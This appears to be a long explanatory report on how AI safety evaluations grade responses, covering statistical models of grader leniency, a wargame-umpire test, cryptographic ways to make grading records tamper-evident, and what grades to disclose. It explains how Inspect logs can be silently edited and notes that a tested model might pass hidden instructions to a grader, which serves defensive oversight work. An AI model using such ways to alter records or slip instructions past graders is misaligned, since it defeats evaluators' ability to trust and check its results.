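position = overall average + grader's leniency + tested model's effect + item's effect + grader-by-item effect

Cut points divide the hidden scale into grades. The log-odds of a grade of j or lower equal the j-th cut point minus the position on that scale. If there are two grades and an average grader would give a response the higher one half the time, a grader one unit more lenient would do so 73% of the time, and a grader one unit stricter 27% of the time.

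The model is Bayesian, so it starts with rough assumptions about the size of each effect, updates them from the grades, and produces a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. In one version, each grader's leniency comes from a distribution for graders of the same type, human or AI. If a grader has given only a few verdicts, the model pulls its estimate of that grader's leniency towards the average for the type, so a few odd verdicts are less likely to make the grader look extreme.

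In one example, a researcher has several people and several models grade the same answers, and Krippendorff's alpha is below zero. Alpha alone can't show why, but the statistical model shows that the people consistently give higher grades than the model graders, and that no grader treats particular items very differently. When Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's estimated leniency and recalculate, alpha is substantially higher. Most of the disagreement was therefore a consistent difference in strictness rather than random, and an evaluator could adjust for it.

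The paper uses only simulated data, so the example shows that the method can find such a pattern, not that real graders behave this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a blog post about the method, stresses that evaluators can use it to assess the graders and the tested models at the same time. This is possible only if the data show who gave each grade.

Readers of strictness estimates should check which end of the scale means strict. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies a related model to hate-speech labels, calls a grader "severe" if they need more convincing before labelling a comment hateful, whereas most people who run safety tests would call that grader lenient.

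### A test that borrows from wargaming

In a wargame, an umpire decides whether a player's action succeeds, often with no correct answer to check the ruling against. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) argues that graders of open-ended AI tests are in the same position and could borrow umpires' methods. Epstein, who founded a wargaming consultancy, tested one of these methods, setting how much freedom the umpire has.

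The test used stored records of 378 actions from nine games. In these games, the umpire sets a target, and an action succeeds if a die roll, after any adjustment, reaches it. Epstein replayed every action with its original die roll and changed only the umpire, which was either the rulebook, a model adjusting the rulebook's figures, a model setting the target itself, or a panel of four models. Because the rolls stayed the same, any change in the outcome came from the umpire.

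The panel changed 40 of the outcomes reached under the rulebook, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The totals differ by only 8, with 271 successful actions under the rulebook and 279 under the panel.

Epstein also ran the same models again on the same actions. Rerunning the models changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when they could only adjust the rulebook's figures, and 14% to 16% when they set the target themselves. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed more outcomes than rerunning a model did, by about 3 percentage points, but nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. Removing one model from the panel changed 3.8% of outcomes.

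The records also showed how many rulings each of the exercise's published conclusions depended on. One conclusion depended on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed every time Epstein re-ran a model. Another depended on 190 rulings and stayed the same in every run but one. A safety score that depends on four flagged responses deserves suspicion, as the 15-ruling conclusion does.

The study can't show which rulings were right, because no person judged the same actions. Epstein also did not record the models' exact versions or temperature settings, so the test may be impossible to repeat exactly.

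Epstein's other recommendations all seem sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether they improve an evaluation. They include logging a reason for every verdict and having someone who did not write the rubric check a sample. Epstein also wants evaluators to publish an "adjudication statement" covering the grading method, the grader's full settings, how often the grader contradicts itself and how many verdicts each conclusion depends on. Epstein has not yet tried the different umpiring methods on an AI evaluation graded with a rubric, where the results could differ.

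### Whether disagreement is noise or information

Some people think individual verdicts aren't worth reporting. If each response has a correct label and graders sometimes miss it, their disagreement is noise, and the evaluator can take a vote, publish the result and ignore which grader gave which verdict.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, argue that keeping only the majority label is wrong for subjective questions, such as whether a text is offensive, which may have no single correct answer. They examined existing datasets in which several people had labelled each text. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. In a dataset about positive and negative sentiment, agreement was similarly low for around a third of 1,481 annotators. Kappa with the majority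 averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, so the majority label represented White annotators slightly better. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

Low agreement with the majority doesn't prove that an annotator had a distinct point of view. Some annotators may have been careless, and kappa also tends to be low for rare labels, as it was for A and B. But nobody can investigate these explanations if the dataset contains only majority labels.

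Epstein's study provides some evidence against this view. Some wargame umpires treat a wide spread of opinions as useful information, and Epstein expected it to mark the hard cases. But the spread barely helped identify them. Epstein's panel of four models overturned the rulebook on 9.1% of actions when the models nearly agreed and on 10.5% when they were furthest apart. The test is narrow, though, because a ruling that differs from the rulebook isn't necessarily wrong or unstable, and Epstein never ran the panel a second time.

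The best way to settle the question in a particular evaluation is to have graders repeat a sample of their work. If A often reverses its own verdicts, much of the disagreement is noise and averaging is reasonable. If A and B both stick to their verdicts, they probably have different standards, as the psychiatrists did, and an average would hide that. In either case, keeping the verdicts lets an evaluator average them later, and they can't be recovered from the average alone. Prabhakaran and colleagues similarly recommend letting the people who use the data choose how to combine the labels.

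### Cost and graders' privacy

Keeping every grader's verdict takes little storage. Sunkavalli kept the full text of 110,571 calls to model graders. Even at five kilobytes each, those calls would take up about half a gigabyte.

Graders' time is a more serious concern. If A and B were people who needed 30 seconds to write a reason for each of their 400 verdicts, they would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on reasons. Asking for reasons only when they flag a response would cut this to 12 minutes, but a grader who missed a harmful response would leave no explanation. A reasonable compromise is to require reasons for every flag and for a random sample of "safe" verdicts. Repeat grading also takes a lot of time, and few researchers seem to do it. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Repeating only a sample would take much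 less time.

Privacy is a harder problem because the most useful records also reveal the most about individual graders. A grader whose verdicts are unusually strict could lose work or face pressure from a developer who dislikes the score. Graders who expect this may also give the verdicts they think others will give, which would make the records less useful.

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels anonymously where possible, and including personal details only when this can be done responsibly. A pseudonym is enough for nearly all the analyses above, since an auditor needs to know whether the same person gave two verdicts but not who that person is. The evaluator can keep the list of real names separately.

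Pseudonyms protect people less in small groups. The sentiment dataset had only one non-binary annotator, so publishing gender next to each label could identify that person to anyone who knew they had taken part. On a panel of three named psychiatrists, colleagues might recognise which one wrote a verdict from the written reasons. The evaluator can reduce the risk by leaving personal details and exact times out of any shared copy. The evaluator should also tell graders before they start who will be able to read their verdicts.

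## The view that grading records must be protected against alteration

An evaluator who keeps every grader's verdict can still change the verdicts later. In the 200-response example, changing two of grader A's verdicts would halve the rate of responses that both graders flagged. People who hold the fourth view want the records to be tamper-evident, meaning an outsider can detect a later change or deletion. Such records don't prevent changes, and they leave room for honest corrections.

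### What Inspect records when a grade changes

AISI's Inspect software is a good example of careful but ordinary record-keeping. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it writes a log for every task it runs, with the task, the tested model, the settings, the time of creation and the overall results. For each item, the log also contains the input, the model's output, the target answer and the score. Inspect stores the provider's own identifier for each request with several model providers, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular call.

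Suppose the evaluator decides that grader A was wrong to call response 117 harmful. If the evaluator changes the score with Inspect's editing function, the software does four things:

1. It puts the new score in a history that still contains the original.
2. It stores the author's name, the time and the reason with the new score.
3. It adds an edit event to the item's list of events, which anyone can see in the log viewer.
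4. It recalculates the totals, so A's harmful rate falls from 6% to 5.5%.

The evaluator still has to save the log, because until then the edit exists only in the computer's memory. An auditor who opens the saved log can see A's original verdict, the name recorded for the person who changed it, and the reason given.

An evaluator making many edits can turn off automatic recalculation and run it once at the end. If they forget to run it, the total in the log won't match the individual scores. An auditor should therefore recalculate the total from those scores, which takes very little time.

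### How someone could change a log without leaving a trace

The edit history records only changes made with the editing function. Inspect also lets a user load a log, alter it in any way and write it back to the same place, so someone could change A's score without leaving a record in the history. AISI writes in its documentation that "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". The sentence is part of a warning about running code from strangers' logs, but it applies just as much to the grades, the times and the edit history.

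UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference manual for these functions, defines the author of an edit as plain text and makes the reason optional. The evaluator could therefore type "grader A" and attribute the change to someone who knew nothing about it.

Old grades can also disappear. When an evaluator grades a saved log again, Inspect normally adds the new scores next to the old ones and creates a new file, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*. But the evaluator can instead replace the old scores and overwrite the old file. Storing the logs online doesn't necessarily protect them, since files in Hugging Face's storage buckets, one of the supported services, can change, according to the documentation. With Amazon's storage service, Inspect can refuse to save a log if the stored file has changed in the meantime. This keeps colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but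 it doesn't stop someone from deliberately altering a grade.

Other software has the same weakness. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing agents, acknowledges that its reports are unsigned and that anyone who handles them could edit them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, checked the documentation of eleven tools that record what agents do and found none that made the stored records tamper-evident. In scientific publishing, *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) found no major computer science conference with a tamper-evident mechanism for tying the numbers in a paper to a real run.

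### A chain of three grades

The basic tool for detecting changes is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. An auditor who has the original hash can check whether the file has changed by recalculating the hash and comparing the two.

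In a hash chain, the evaluator calculates each record's hash from the record and the previous hash, so each hash depends on every earlier record.

In a toy example, each record is the response number followed by 1 for harmful or 0 for safe. The hash function adds the previous record's hash to this number, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

| Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
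| Response 116, safe | (0 + 1160) × 37 = 42,920 | 920 |
| Response 117, harmful | (920 + 1171) × 37 = 77,367 | 367 |
| Response 118, safe | (367 + 1180) × 37 = 57,239 | 239 |

Suppose someone changes the grade for response 117 to safe, so the second record becomes 1170. Whether a check fails depends on what else they change.

| What they change | Stored hashes | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
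| Nothing | 920, 367, 239 | All three match |
| The grade | 920, 367, 239 | The second record fails, because its hash should now be 330 |
| The grade and the second hash | 920, 330, 239 | The third record fails, because its hash should now be 870 |
| The grade, the second hash and the third hash | 920, 330, 870 | All three match |

The toy function has only 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could easily find another record with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77.

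### Why someone outside must hold a copy

In the last row of the table, the grade is false and every check passes. Rebuilding the chain took two calculations, and a computer could rebuild one with 400 verdicts in well under a second. So a hash chain catches only careless tampering if the evaluator holds the only copy. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed linking records together, but noted that a forger could still prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

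The solution is to give the latest hash to someone else. If the evaluator had sent 239 to an auditor when the grading finished, the auditor would later calculate 870 and know that something had changed. The auditor doesn't need to see any prompts, responses or grades until there is a reason to check them. (Anyone could work out a yes-or-no verdict from its hash by trying both answers, so each record should also include a secret random number.)

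In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggested much the same arrangement for company accounts. A company would chain its own records and send the final hash for each period to an outside service. They also proposed printing hashes in newspapers, because libraries keep copies in many places. The company Surety has used this method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows one of its hashes printed in the *New York Times*. To replace that hash, a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper all over the world. Surety's customers still have to trust it not to turn records away, and trust the newspaper to print the same hash in every copy.

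An evaluator could also choose a friendly outsider who would agree to swap the hash. Haber and Stornetta's second scheme makes this harder by using the record's hash to pick witnesses at random from a large pool. Each witness signs the hash and adds the time. If half the pool were willing to lie and the scheme used 40 witnesses, a forger would have to try about a trillion versions of the record before drawing 40 liars. A pool that large would be difficult to find for safety evaluations, but even a few independent witnesses would be better than one chosen by the evaluator.

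An outside copy protects the records only after the evaluator sends it. If the evaluator changes a record before then, the auditor can't detect that change from the copy. The evaluator should therefore send hashes of the records during grading, before anyone has calculated the score.

### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature can replace the typed name in an Inspect log. The grader has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If the grader signs each verdict, the evaluator can't alter or invent one without the private key.

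Signing verdicts with a secret key works better for human graders than for model graders. A model can't keep a key secret by itself, so the evaluator's software would normally hold the key. The signature would then show only that the verdict came from the evaluator's system, which an auditor probably knew already.

To get a trusted timestamp, the evaluator sends a record's hash to a separate service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The timestamp proves that the record existed by then, but not when someone created it. If A's verdict has a timestamp of 14 October and the evaluator calculated the score on 20 October, A can't have changed the verdict in response to the score. But A might have graded the response weeks before the 14th.

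The timestamping service might itself give a record a false date. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta linked every customer's request to the ones before it. The service can't easily add a record with last month's date, because other customers already hold last month's certificates and the new record isn't in them.

Timestamps also make signatures useful for longer. If someone steals A's private key next year, they can forge new verdicts in A's name. Bayer and colleagues point out that a signed document timestamped before the theft is still good evidence, since only the real signer could have produced it then.

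### Append-only logs

Checking a single verdict in a long chain can mean recalculating hundreds of hashes. A Merkle tree makes this faster. The evaluator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until only one hash is left, called the root. To check one verdict, an auditor needs only the other hash in the pair at each level. For A and B's 400 verdicts, that is at most nine hashes.

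*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs, built with Merkle trees, of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The logs are append-only, so an operator can add records, but an auditor can detect whether old ones have been changed or removed.

Suppose a log contains four verdicts and an auditor saves its root. The evaluator later adds three more verdicts. The new root is the hash of the old root combined with a hash that covers the three new verdicts. The auditor asks for the hash of the new verdicts, combines it with the saved root and checks that the result matches the new root. If anyone had altered one of the first four verdicts, the two wouldn't match. To correct a mistake, the evaluator adds a new record, and both versions stay in the log.

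The operator could still show one version of the log to the auditor and another to the public. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people must treat each log as a trusted third party. One defence is to have several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it, so that a false version would need its own set of signatures.

Evaluators wouldn't need to design this from scratch. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, sets out an internet standard in which a service adds a signed statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service. The standard was designed with software suppliers in mind, but a statement could also contain the hash of a grading log.

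Seyedkazemi Ardebili has built an experimental system, NovaFabric, that combines signatures, timestamps and an append-only log to protect records of what agents did. It detected all three kinds of tampering tested. The records included every expected call to a model but, on average, only about 65% of the evidence they were supposed to have, because the system doesn't yet capture some types of event. Signing a record doesn't reveal these gaps. No independent verifier has tried the system yet.

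### Hardware that attests to what it ran

Signatures and logs protect a verdict only after it is recorded. To show that the named model grader produced it using the stated rubric, an evaluator can use attested hardware. The chip runs a program in isolation and encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or change what is inside. It also produces an attestation, which is a hash of the software it loads, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider compares the hash with that of the approved software before trusting the result.

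In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that ran three standard tests on a small Llama model, including one for toxic responses. The attestation links hashes of the model, test code and test data to the final result. Running the model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and was about 110 times slower. Most of the difference arose because the hardware they chose couldn't use a graphics processor.

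The prototype publishes only a total for each test. To keep each grader's verdicts as well, an evaluator would have to program the system to release them, or at least a hash of them.

More recent hardware is much faster. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an attested graphics processor and cite an overhead of less than 5%. The prompts came from a private part of AILuminate, a safety test, and Google never saw them in readable form. The researchers believe this was the first use of the technology to keep an advanced model secret from the test's owner and the test secret from the model's owner.

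Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on independent AI evaluation, graded the model's responses. The attestation therefore covered how the model produced the responses but not how people graded them. This limit applies to any evaluation with human graders, since a chip can't attest to what a person read or thought.

The test also required a lot of trust in Google, which owned the model and the cloud service. AVERI knew and accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues plan to reduce the dependence on Google.

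Relying on a chip's attestation always means trusting its manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a sceptic can choose which attestation to believe. But every extra chip would hold a copy of the secret model and test, and one faulty chip could leak them.

### A design for grading grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) combines most of these tools in a design for agencies that use a language model to help grade research proposals. The agencies want to keep the model and rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. Applicants want proof that the agency used the rubric it approved and didn't change their grade afterwards. Safety evaluators often have the same conflict, since a developer who knows a rubric in detail could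 train a model to do well on it.

The design has five layers:

1. **Intake:** the agency hashes the original file, strips out hidden text and other invisible content, and hashes the cleaned version. It also records anything that looks like an instruction to the grader.
2. **Start-up:** the attested hardware loads the model, rubric and prompt and signs a hash of them. An outside verifier compares this with a list of approved hashes that the agency published earlier.
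3. **Grading:** the model grades the cleaned proposal inside the protected hardware.
4. **Signing:** before the grade leaves the hardware, the system signs it together with the earlier hashes, the attestation and a trusted timestamp.
5. **Logging:** the agency adds the signed bundle to an append-only log.

Anyone with the bundle, the approved list and the manufacturer's certificates can check the signatures and hashes. They also need the original submission to confirm that the agency graded the right file.

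| What the verifier checks | What a failed check would mean |
|---|---|
| The chip's signature | The attestation isn't from genuine hardware |
| The hash of the model, rubric and prompt | The agency used a version it hadn't approved |
| The hash of the grade and reasons | Someone changed them after the model produced them |
| The hash of the original file | The agency graded a different file |
| The timestamp | The record may date from after the dispute began |

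The intake layer is the weakest part, because it runs outside the protected hardware. The hash of the original file shows which file arrived, but not whether the cleaning step removed an important paragraph. To find out, an auditor would have to clean the file again under the same rules and compare the results. In a safety evaluation, the cleaning step would be applied to the tested model's response. It might stop the model from passing hidden instructions to the grader, but it could also delete the harmful part of the response.

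The agency also keeps the list of approved hashes. Bicakci recognises this as a conflict of interest and would prefer an independent body to hold the list. The five checks can't show whether the agency graded a proposal several times and kept the result it liked. Detecting that would require a log of every attempt.

Bicakci proposes this design but reports no working system or measurements, and says that an agency would have to measure the overhead for itself. The prototypes by Schnabl and colleagues and by Trask and colleagues suggest that the hardware part is feasible, but neither tested the whole design. Bicakci also considers mathematical proofs that a computation was correct, which would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but judges them far too slow for large language models at present.

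### When the protected record is wrong

If a grader mistakenly calls a harmful response safe and then signs, timestamps and logs the verdict, the record will pass every check. Bicakci says that attestation doesn't show whether the model grades well or whether the rubric is sensible. GPT-5.5 would have graded the medical replies just as leniently inside attested hardware. The copied verdicts that Anand found could also have gone into an append-only log without any check failing.

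The information entered into a record can also be false. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on a memory system for language models, warns that hashes and signatures don't stop someone from inventing a run or reporting only the favourable ones. Similarly, anyone who holds a NovaFabric signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. Even a transcript that an evaluator saved honestly may be inaccurate. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of the research organisation's staff and one from Redwood Research report that roughly 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated contained small false entries.

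A reader who learns that a safety score is "cryptographically verified" may assume the score is right, but the verification covers only how the evaluator produced or stored it. Evaluators who publish such a claim should say which steps it covers.

Protecting the records still helps to find wrong grades. An expert who checks A's verdicts six months later needs to know that they are the ones A gave. If the expert finds that A was too lenient, the evaluator can't quietly replace the verdicts and deny the mistake. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar argument about suppliers, that transparency doesn't prevent dishonesty but makes it possible to hold people accountable. Accountability depends on someone looking at the records, which is far from guaranteed.

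False inputs are harder to deal with, but evaluators can reduce them by recording events outside the tested model's reach. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a recent proposal in which the services an agent uses sign receipts for the requests they receive. An auditor could compare those receipts with the agent's transcript to find false entries, which would have no matching receipt.

The simplest protection, and probably the best one for most evaluators to start with, is to hash the grading log at the end of each day and email the hash to an auditor. This takes little effort, and it exposes any later change to the grades as long as the auditor keeps the email and eventually checks the log against it. Attested hardware is worth the extra effort when the developer won't share the model and the evaluator won't share the test, or when outsiders have good reason to doubt which model did the grading.

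## How much of the grading should be disclosed, and to whom

An auditor who holds only a hash can check that nobody has changed the grades, but can't tell whether the grades were any good. To judge that, someone outside the evaluation team has to see more. An evaluator could publish a summary of how the grading worked, release the individual grades, or let a few chosen auditors see nearly everything.

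### A published summary

A summary takes the least work to produce and is the least likely to leak anything dangerous. Readers can also use it to calculate results it doesn't state, even without access to individual verdicts. Suppose the evaluator of the 200 responses publishes only an average harmful rate of 6% and a percent agreement of 92%. Graders A and B must have given 24 "harmful" labels between them and disagreed on 16 responses, so both flagged (24 − 16) / 2 = 4. The harmful rate is therefore 2% if both graders must flag a response and 10% if one flag is enough.

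This works only for two graders and two labels. With eight graders, as in Wan and colleagues' comparison, a response can receive any of 256 combinations of verdicts, and readers can infer very little from two figures about which ones occurred.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), covers most of what a good summary needs. ISED wants evaluators to disclose the prompt and version of any model grader, the rubric for human graders, how far people checked the automated grades, and their own relationship with the developer. ISED doesn't ask for individual verdicts or the agreement between graders.

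Some evaluators already publish this kind of detail. The American and British government institutes for AI safety (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) published a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one appendix on how the US institute developed its model grader and another on the grader's prompt.

The drawback is that readers have to trust whoever wrote the summary, including their choice of what to leave out. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, and that they share too little for outsiders to tell how badly the tests underestimate a model's abilities.

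### What STREAM asks about graders

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what such a summary should contain when a test measures whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, is a checklist of questions about a developer's published report. The table gives the questions about grading, with invented answers for a test like the one A and B graded.

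| STREAM's question | Applies to | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many items were there? | All tests | 200 responses |
| What type of item, and how did scoring work? | All tests | Open-ended answers, harmful if both graders flag them |
| How did the developer create the grading criteria and control their quality? | All tests | Two chemists wrote the rubric and a third tried it on 30 responses |
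| Who were the graders? | Human graders | Two chemists with five years' laboratory experience |
| What was the grading process? | Human graders | Each graded alone, then they discussed disagreements |
| How much did the graders agree? | Human graders | 4 both harmful, 16 split, 180 both safe |
| Which model did the grading, and how had the developer modified it? | Model graders | A named snapshot, with no extra training |
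| What was the automated process? | Model graders | One call per response, using a published prompt |
| Did the developer compare the model grader with people or other model graders? | Model graders | Yes, on 50 responses that experts had labelled |

The checklist doesn't name a statistic for agreement. A developer could therefore answer the sixth question with "92%", which sounds much better than a kappa of 0.29. The last question asks whether a comparison took place, but a reader also needs the result, preferably with missed harm and false alarms shown separately. None of the questions asks for individual verdicts.

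Other parts of the checklist make some kinds of manipulation harder. One question is how many times the developer ran the test, which helps readers judge whether it published only the best run. Another is which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. A developer that answers this before the test can't easily change the criteria afterwards.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer that used a bad grader and described it accurately would still do well under STREAM.

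They also give an example of a change that readers need to know about. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a biology test called ProtocolQA with open-ended ones, to make it harder and more realistic. This also affects the grading, because a simple program can mark a multiple-choice answer, while marking an open-ended one takes judgement.

Some answers could help someone build a weapon. For these, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving the details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and printing a statement from that body.

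### The biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 is a useful case because people graded it and the result informed a decision about risk. STREAM's first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. It treats studies of people working with a model as a different method, but many of the same questions apply to them. The table uses the passages from Anthropic's system card that Mowshowitz quotes.

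| STREAM's question | What the quoted passages contain |
|---|---|
| Number of items | 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in one about rare earths, but no number of reports |
| Scoring method | A composite score, a feasibility score out of 10 and an estimate of working days |
| Origin and quality of the criteria | Nothing |
| Who the graders were | The word "graders", with no number or background |
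| Grading process | Nothing |
| Agreement between graders | Nothing |

Mowshowitz quotes only parts of the card, so Anthropic may have included the missing information elsewhere in it. Readers need that information to interpret the figures. If the estimate of 15 working days without the model is an average, every grader may have said 15, or half may have said 5 and half 25. The rise from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 could mean that the new model is more useful, or that a different group of graders was more pessimistic about working without it.

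The participants' opinions are consistent with the graders' estimate. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. But they had just spent hours using the model and, as far as the quoted passages show, none of them had tried the task without it.

The grades matter because Anthropic has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold called CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, describes crossing it as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have crossed it. STREAM's question about "ruling in" a capability is meant to get this information, which publishing every grade would not supply.

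### How often researchers report agreement

Research papers often leave out grader agreement too. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic.

That percentage describes these 55 papers and may not hold for the whole field. Caban picked the papers by hand to cover nine categories, including benchmarks that use agreement statistics correctly, benchmarks whose statistic doesn't suit their design, and failures of agreement in safety-critical work. The percentage therefore depends partly on how many papers Caban put in each category.

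Caban coded the papers first, and then three language models from different companies coded all 55 independently. The four raters had an alpha of 0.834 on whether a paper reported any chance-corrected statistic, above even Caban's strictest threshold. No second person coded the papers, and the models could have made the same mistakes, such as overlooking a statistic in an appendix. Still, whether a paper reports such a statistic is a fairly simple factual question, so the count of 26 is probably about right.

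Caban's broader claim, that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete agreement statistic or none at all, is weaker. The four raters' individual figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, and they agreed much less on this question.

A missing agreement statistic isn't always a fault. Three of the four well-known agent benchmarks that Caban examined closely used a single fixed rule to score every run, so there was no agreement between graders to report. Their developers could still have checked the rule against human judgement. Caban wants to add a required field for agreement to EvalCards, an existing template for describing how an evaluation works.

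### What Anthropic tells other evaluators to report

Anthropic published recommendations on November 13, 2026. According to Ryan, the company wants developers to start by defining what they are measuring, validating model graders against human judgement and reporting statistical uncertainty. It also recommends documenting the test's configuration so others can reproduce the results.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, is more specific about graders. It says applicants should calibrate graders against expert labels, report the agreement, read a sample of transcripts by hand and consider grading with a different model from the ones under test. The common faults it lists include failing to measure or share agreement between graders and letting a model grade itself or a related model. By that standard, Anthropic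 should report how well the graders in its own biology exercise agreed on feasibility.

Governments give similar advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias. It also says that evaluators who revise a rubric after seeing early results should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. That last record would show whether someone had kept rewording the rubric until the score improved. But the document mainly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make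 up much of safety testing.

Evaluation reports need to cover their graders even when they report uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval accounts for the choice of questions, but if the grader is too lenient, the whole interval will be too high.

### Releasing individual grades

The best argument for releasing individual grades is that outsiders can recompute the score instead of accepting the evaluator's choices. Evaluators can usually release the grades without disclosing dangerous content. For A and B, a 400-line file would be enough, with each line giving a code for the response, a code for the grader and the verdict.

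A reader of that file couldn't tell whether grader A was right about response 117, because the file doesn't include the response. Outsiders can check reliability from coded verdicts, but they need the responses to check validity, and releasing those is much riskier.

Some responses contain instructions for causing harm, and the graders' reasons can too. If a biologist gives a plan 3 out of 10 and explains which step would fail, the explanation could help someone fix the plan. In tests of attacks on a model's safeguards, even verdicts without reasons can be risky if they are published with the technique that produced each response, because anyone can then see which technique works best. The evaluator could replace the technique names with codes, but readers would then find it harder to tell whether the graders struggle with a particular kind of attack.

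Test items can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they have seen the test. ISED recommends keeping some items private and comparing a model's results on the private and public ones. A much better result on the public items would suggest that the model had trained on them. How many to keep private is an open question. In ISED's view, the risk falls substantially only if a large proportion is kept private, since developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training.

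A sensible compromise is to publish coded verdicts for every response and the full text of a small random sample, after removing anything hazardous. Someone other than the evaluator should draw the sample, because the evaluator could otherwise pick the responses that were easiest to grade. The evaluator should also say how many responses it removed, because in a weapons test those may matter most.

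Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold verdicts, because a competitor would learn very little from a column of "harmful" and "safe" labels. Full transcripts, however, can reveal private instructions, tools and unreleased models. The rubric is an intermediate case, because other developers could train their models to satisfy it, but readers can't interpret the grades without it.

### Different records for different readers

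ISED suggests adjusting disclosure to the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix its model. For grading records, the division between the public and a trusted auditor might look like this:

| Record | Public | Trusted auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and grader's prompt | Yes, without hazardous details | Complete |
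| Agreement on each criterion | Yes | Yes |
| Verdicts, with codes for responses and graders | Yes, unless they reveal which attacks work | Yes |
| Graders' reasons | A checked sample | All |
| Responses and transcripts | A checked random sample | All |
| Graders' names | No | Only if needed to investigate a problem |

Anyone could recompute a score from the public columns alone, and the auditor could look for wrong grades. This division works only if the public has reason to trust the auditor and the developer is willing to give the auditor access.

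### What auditors can see now

The best argument for full access is that it lets an auditor trace a doubtful figure back to the transcript, the graders and the staff who ran the test. Until recently, outside reviewers had no such access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that the early work METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did with the developers of GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit of either model. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

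METR later saw more evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only a report has to rely on the developer's account of the grading.

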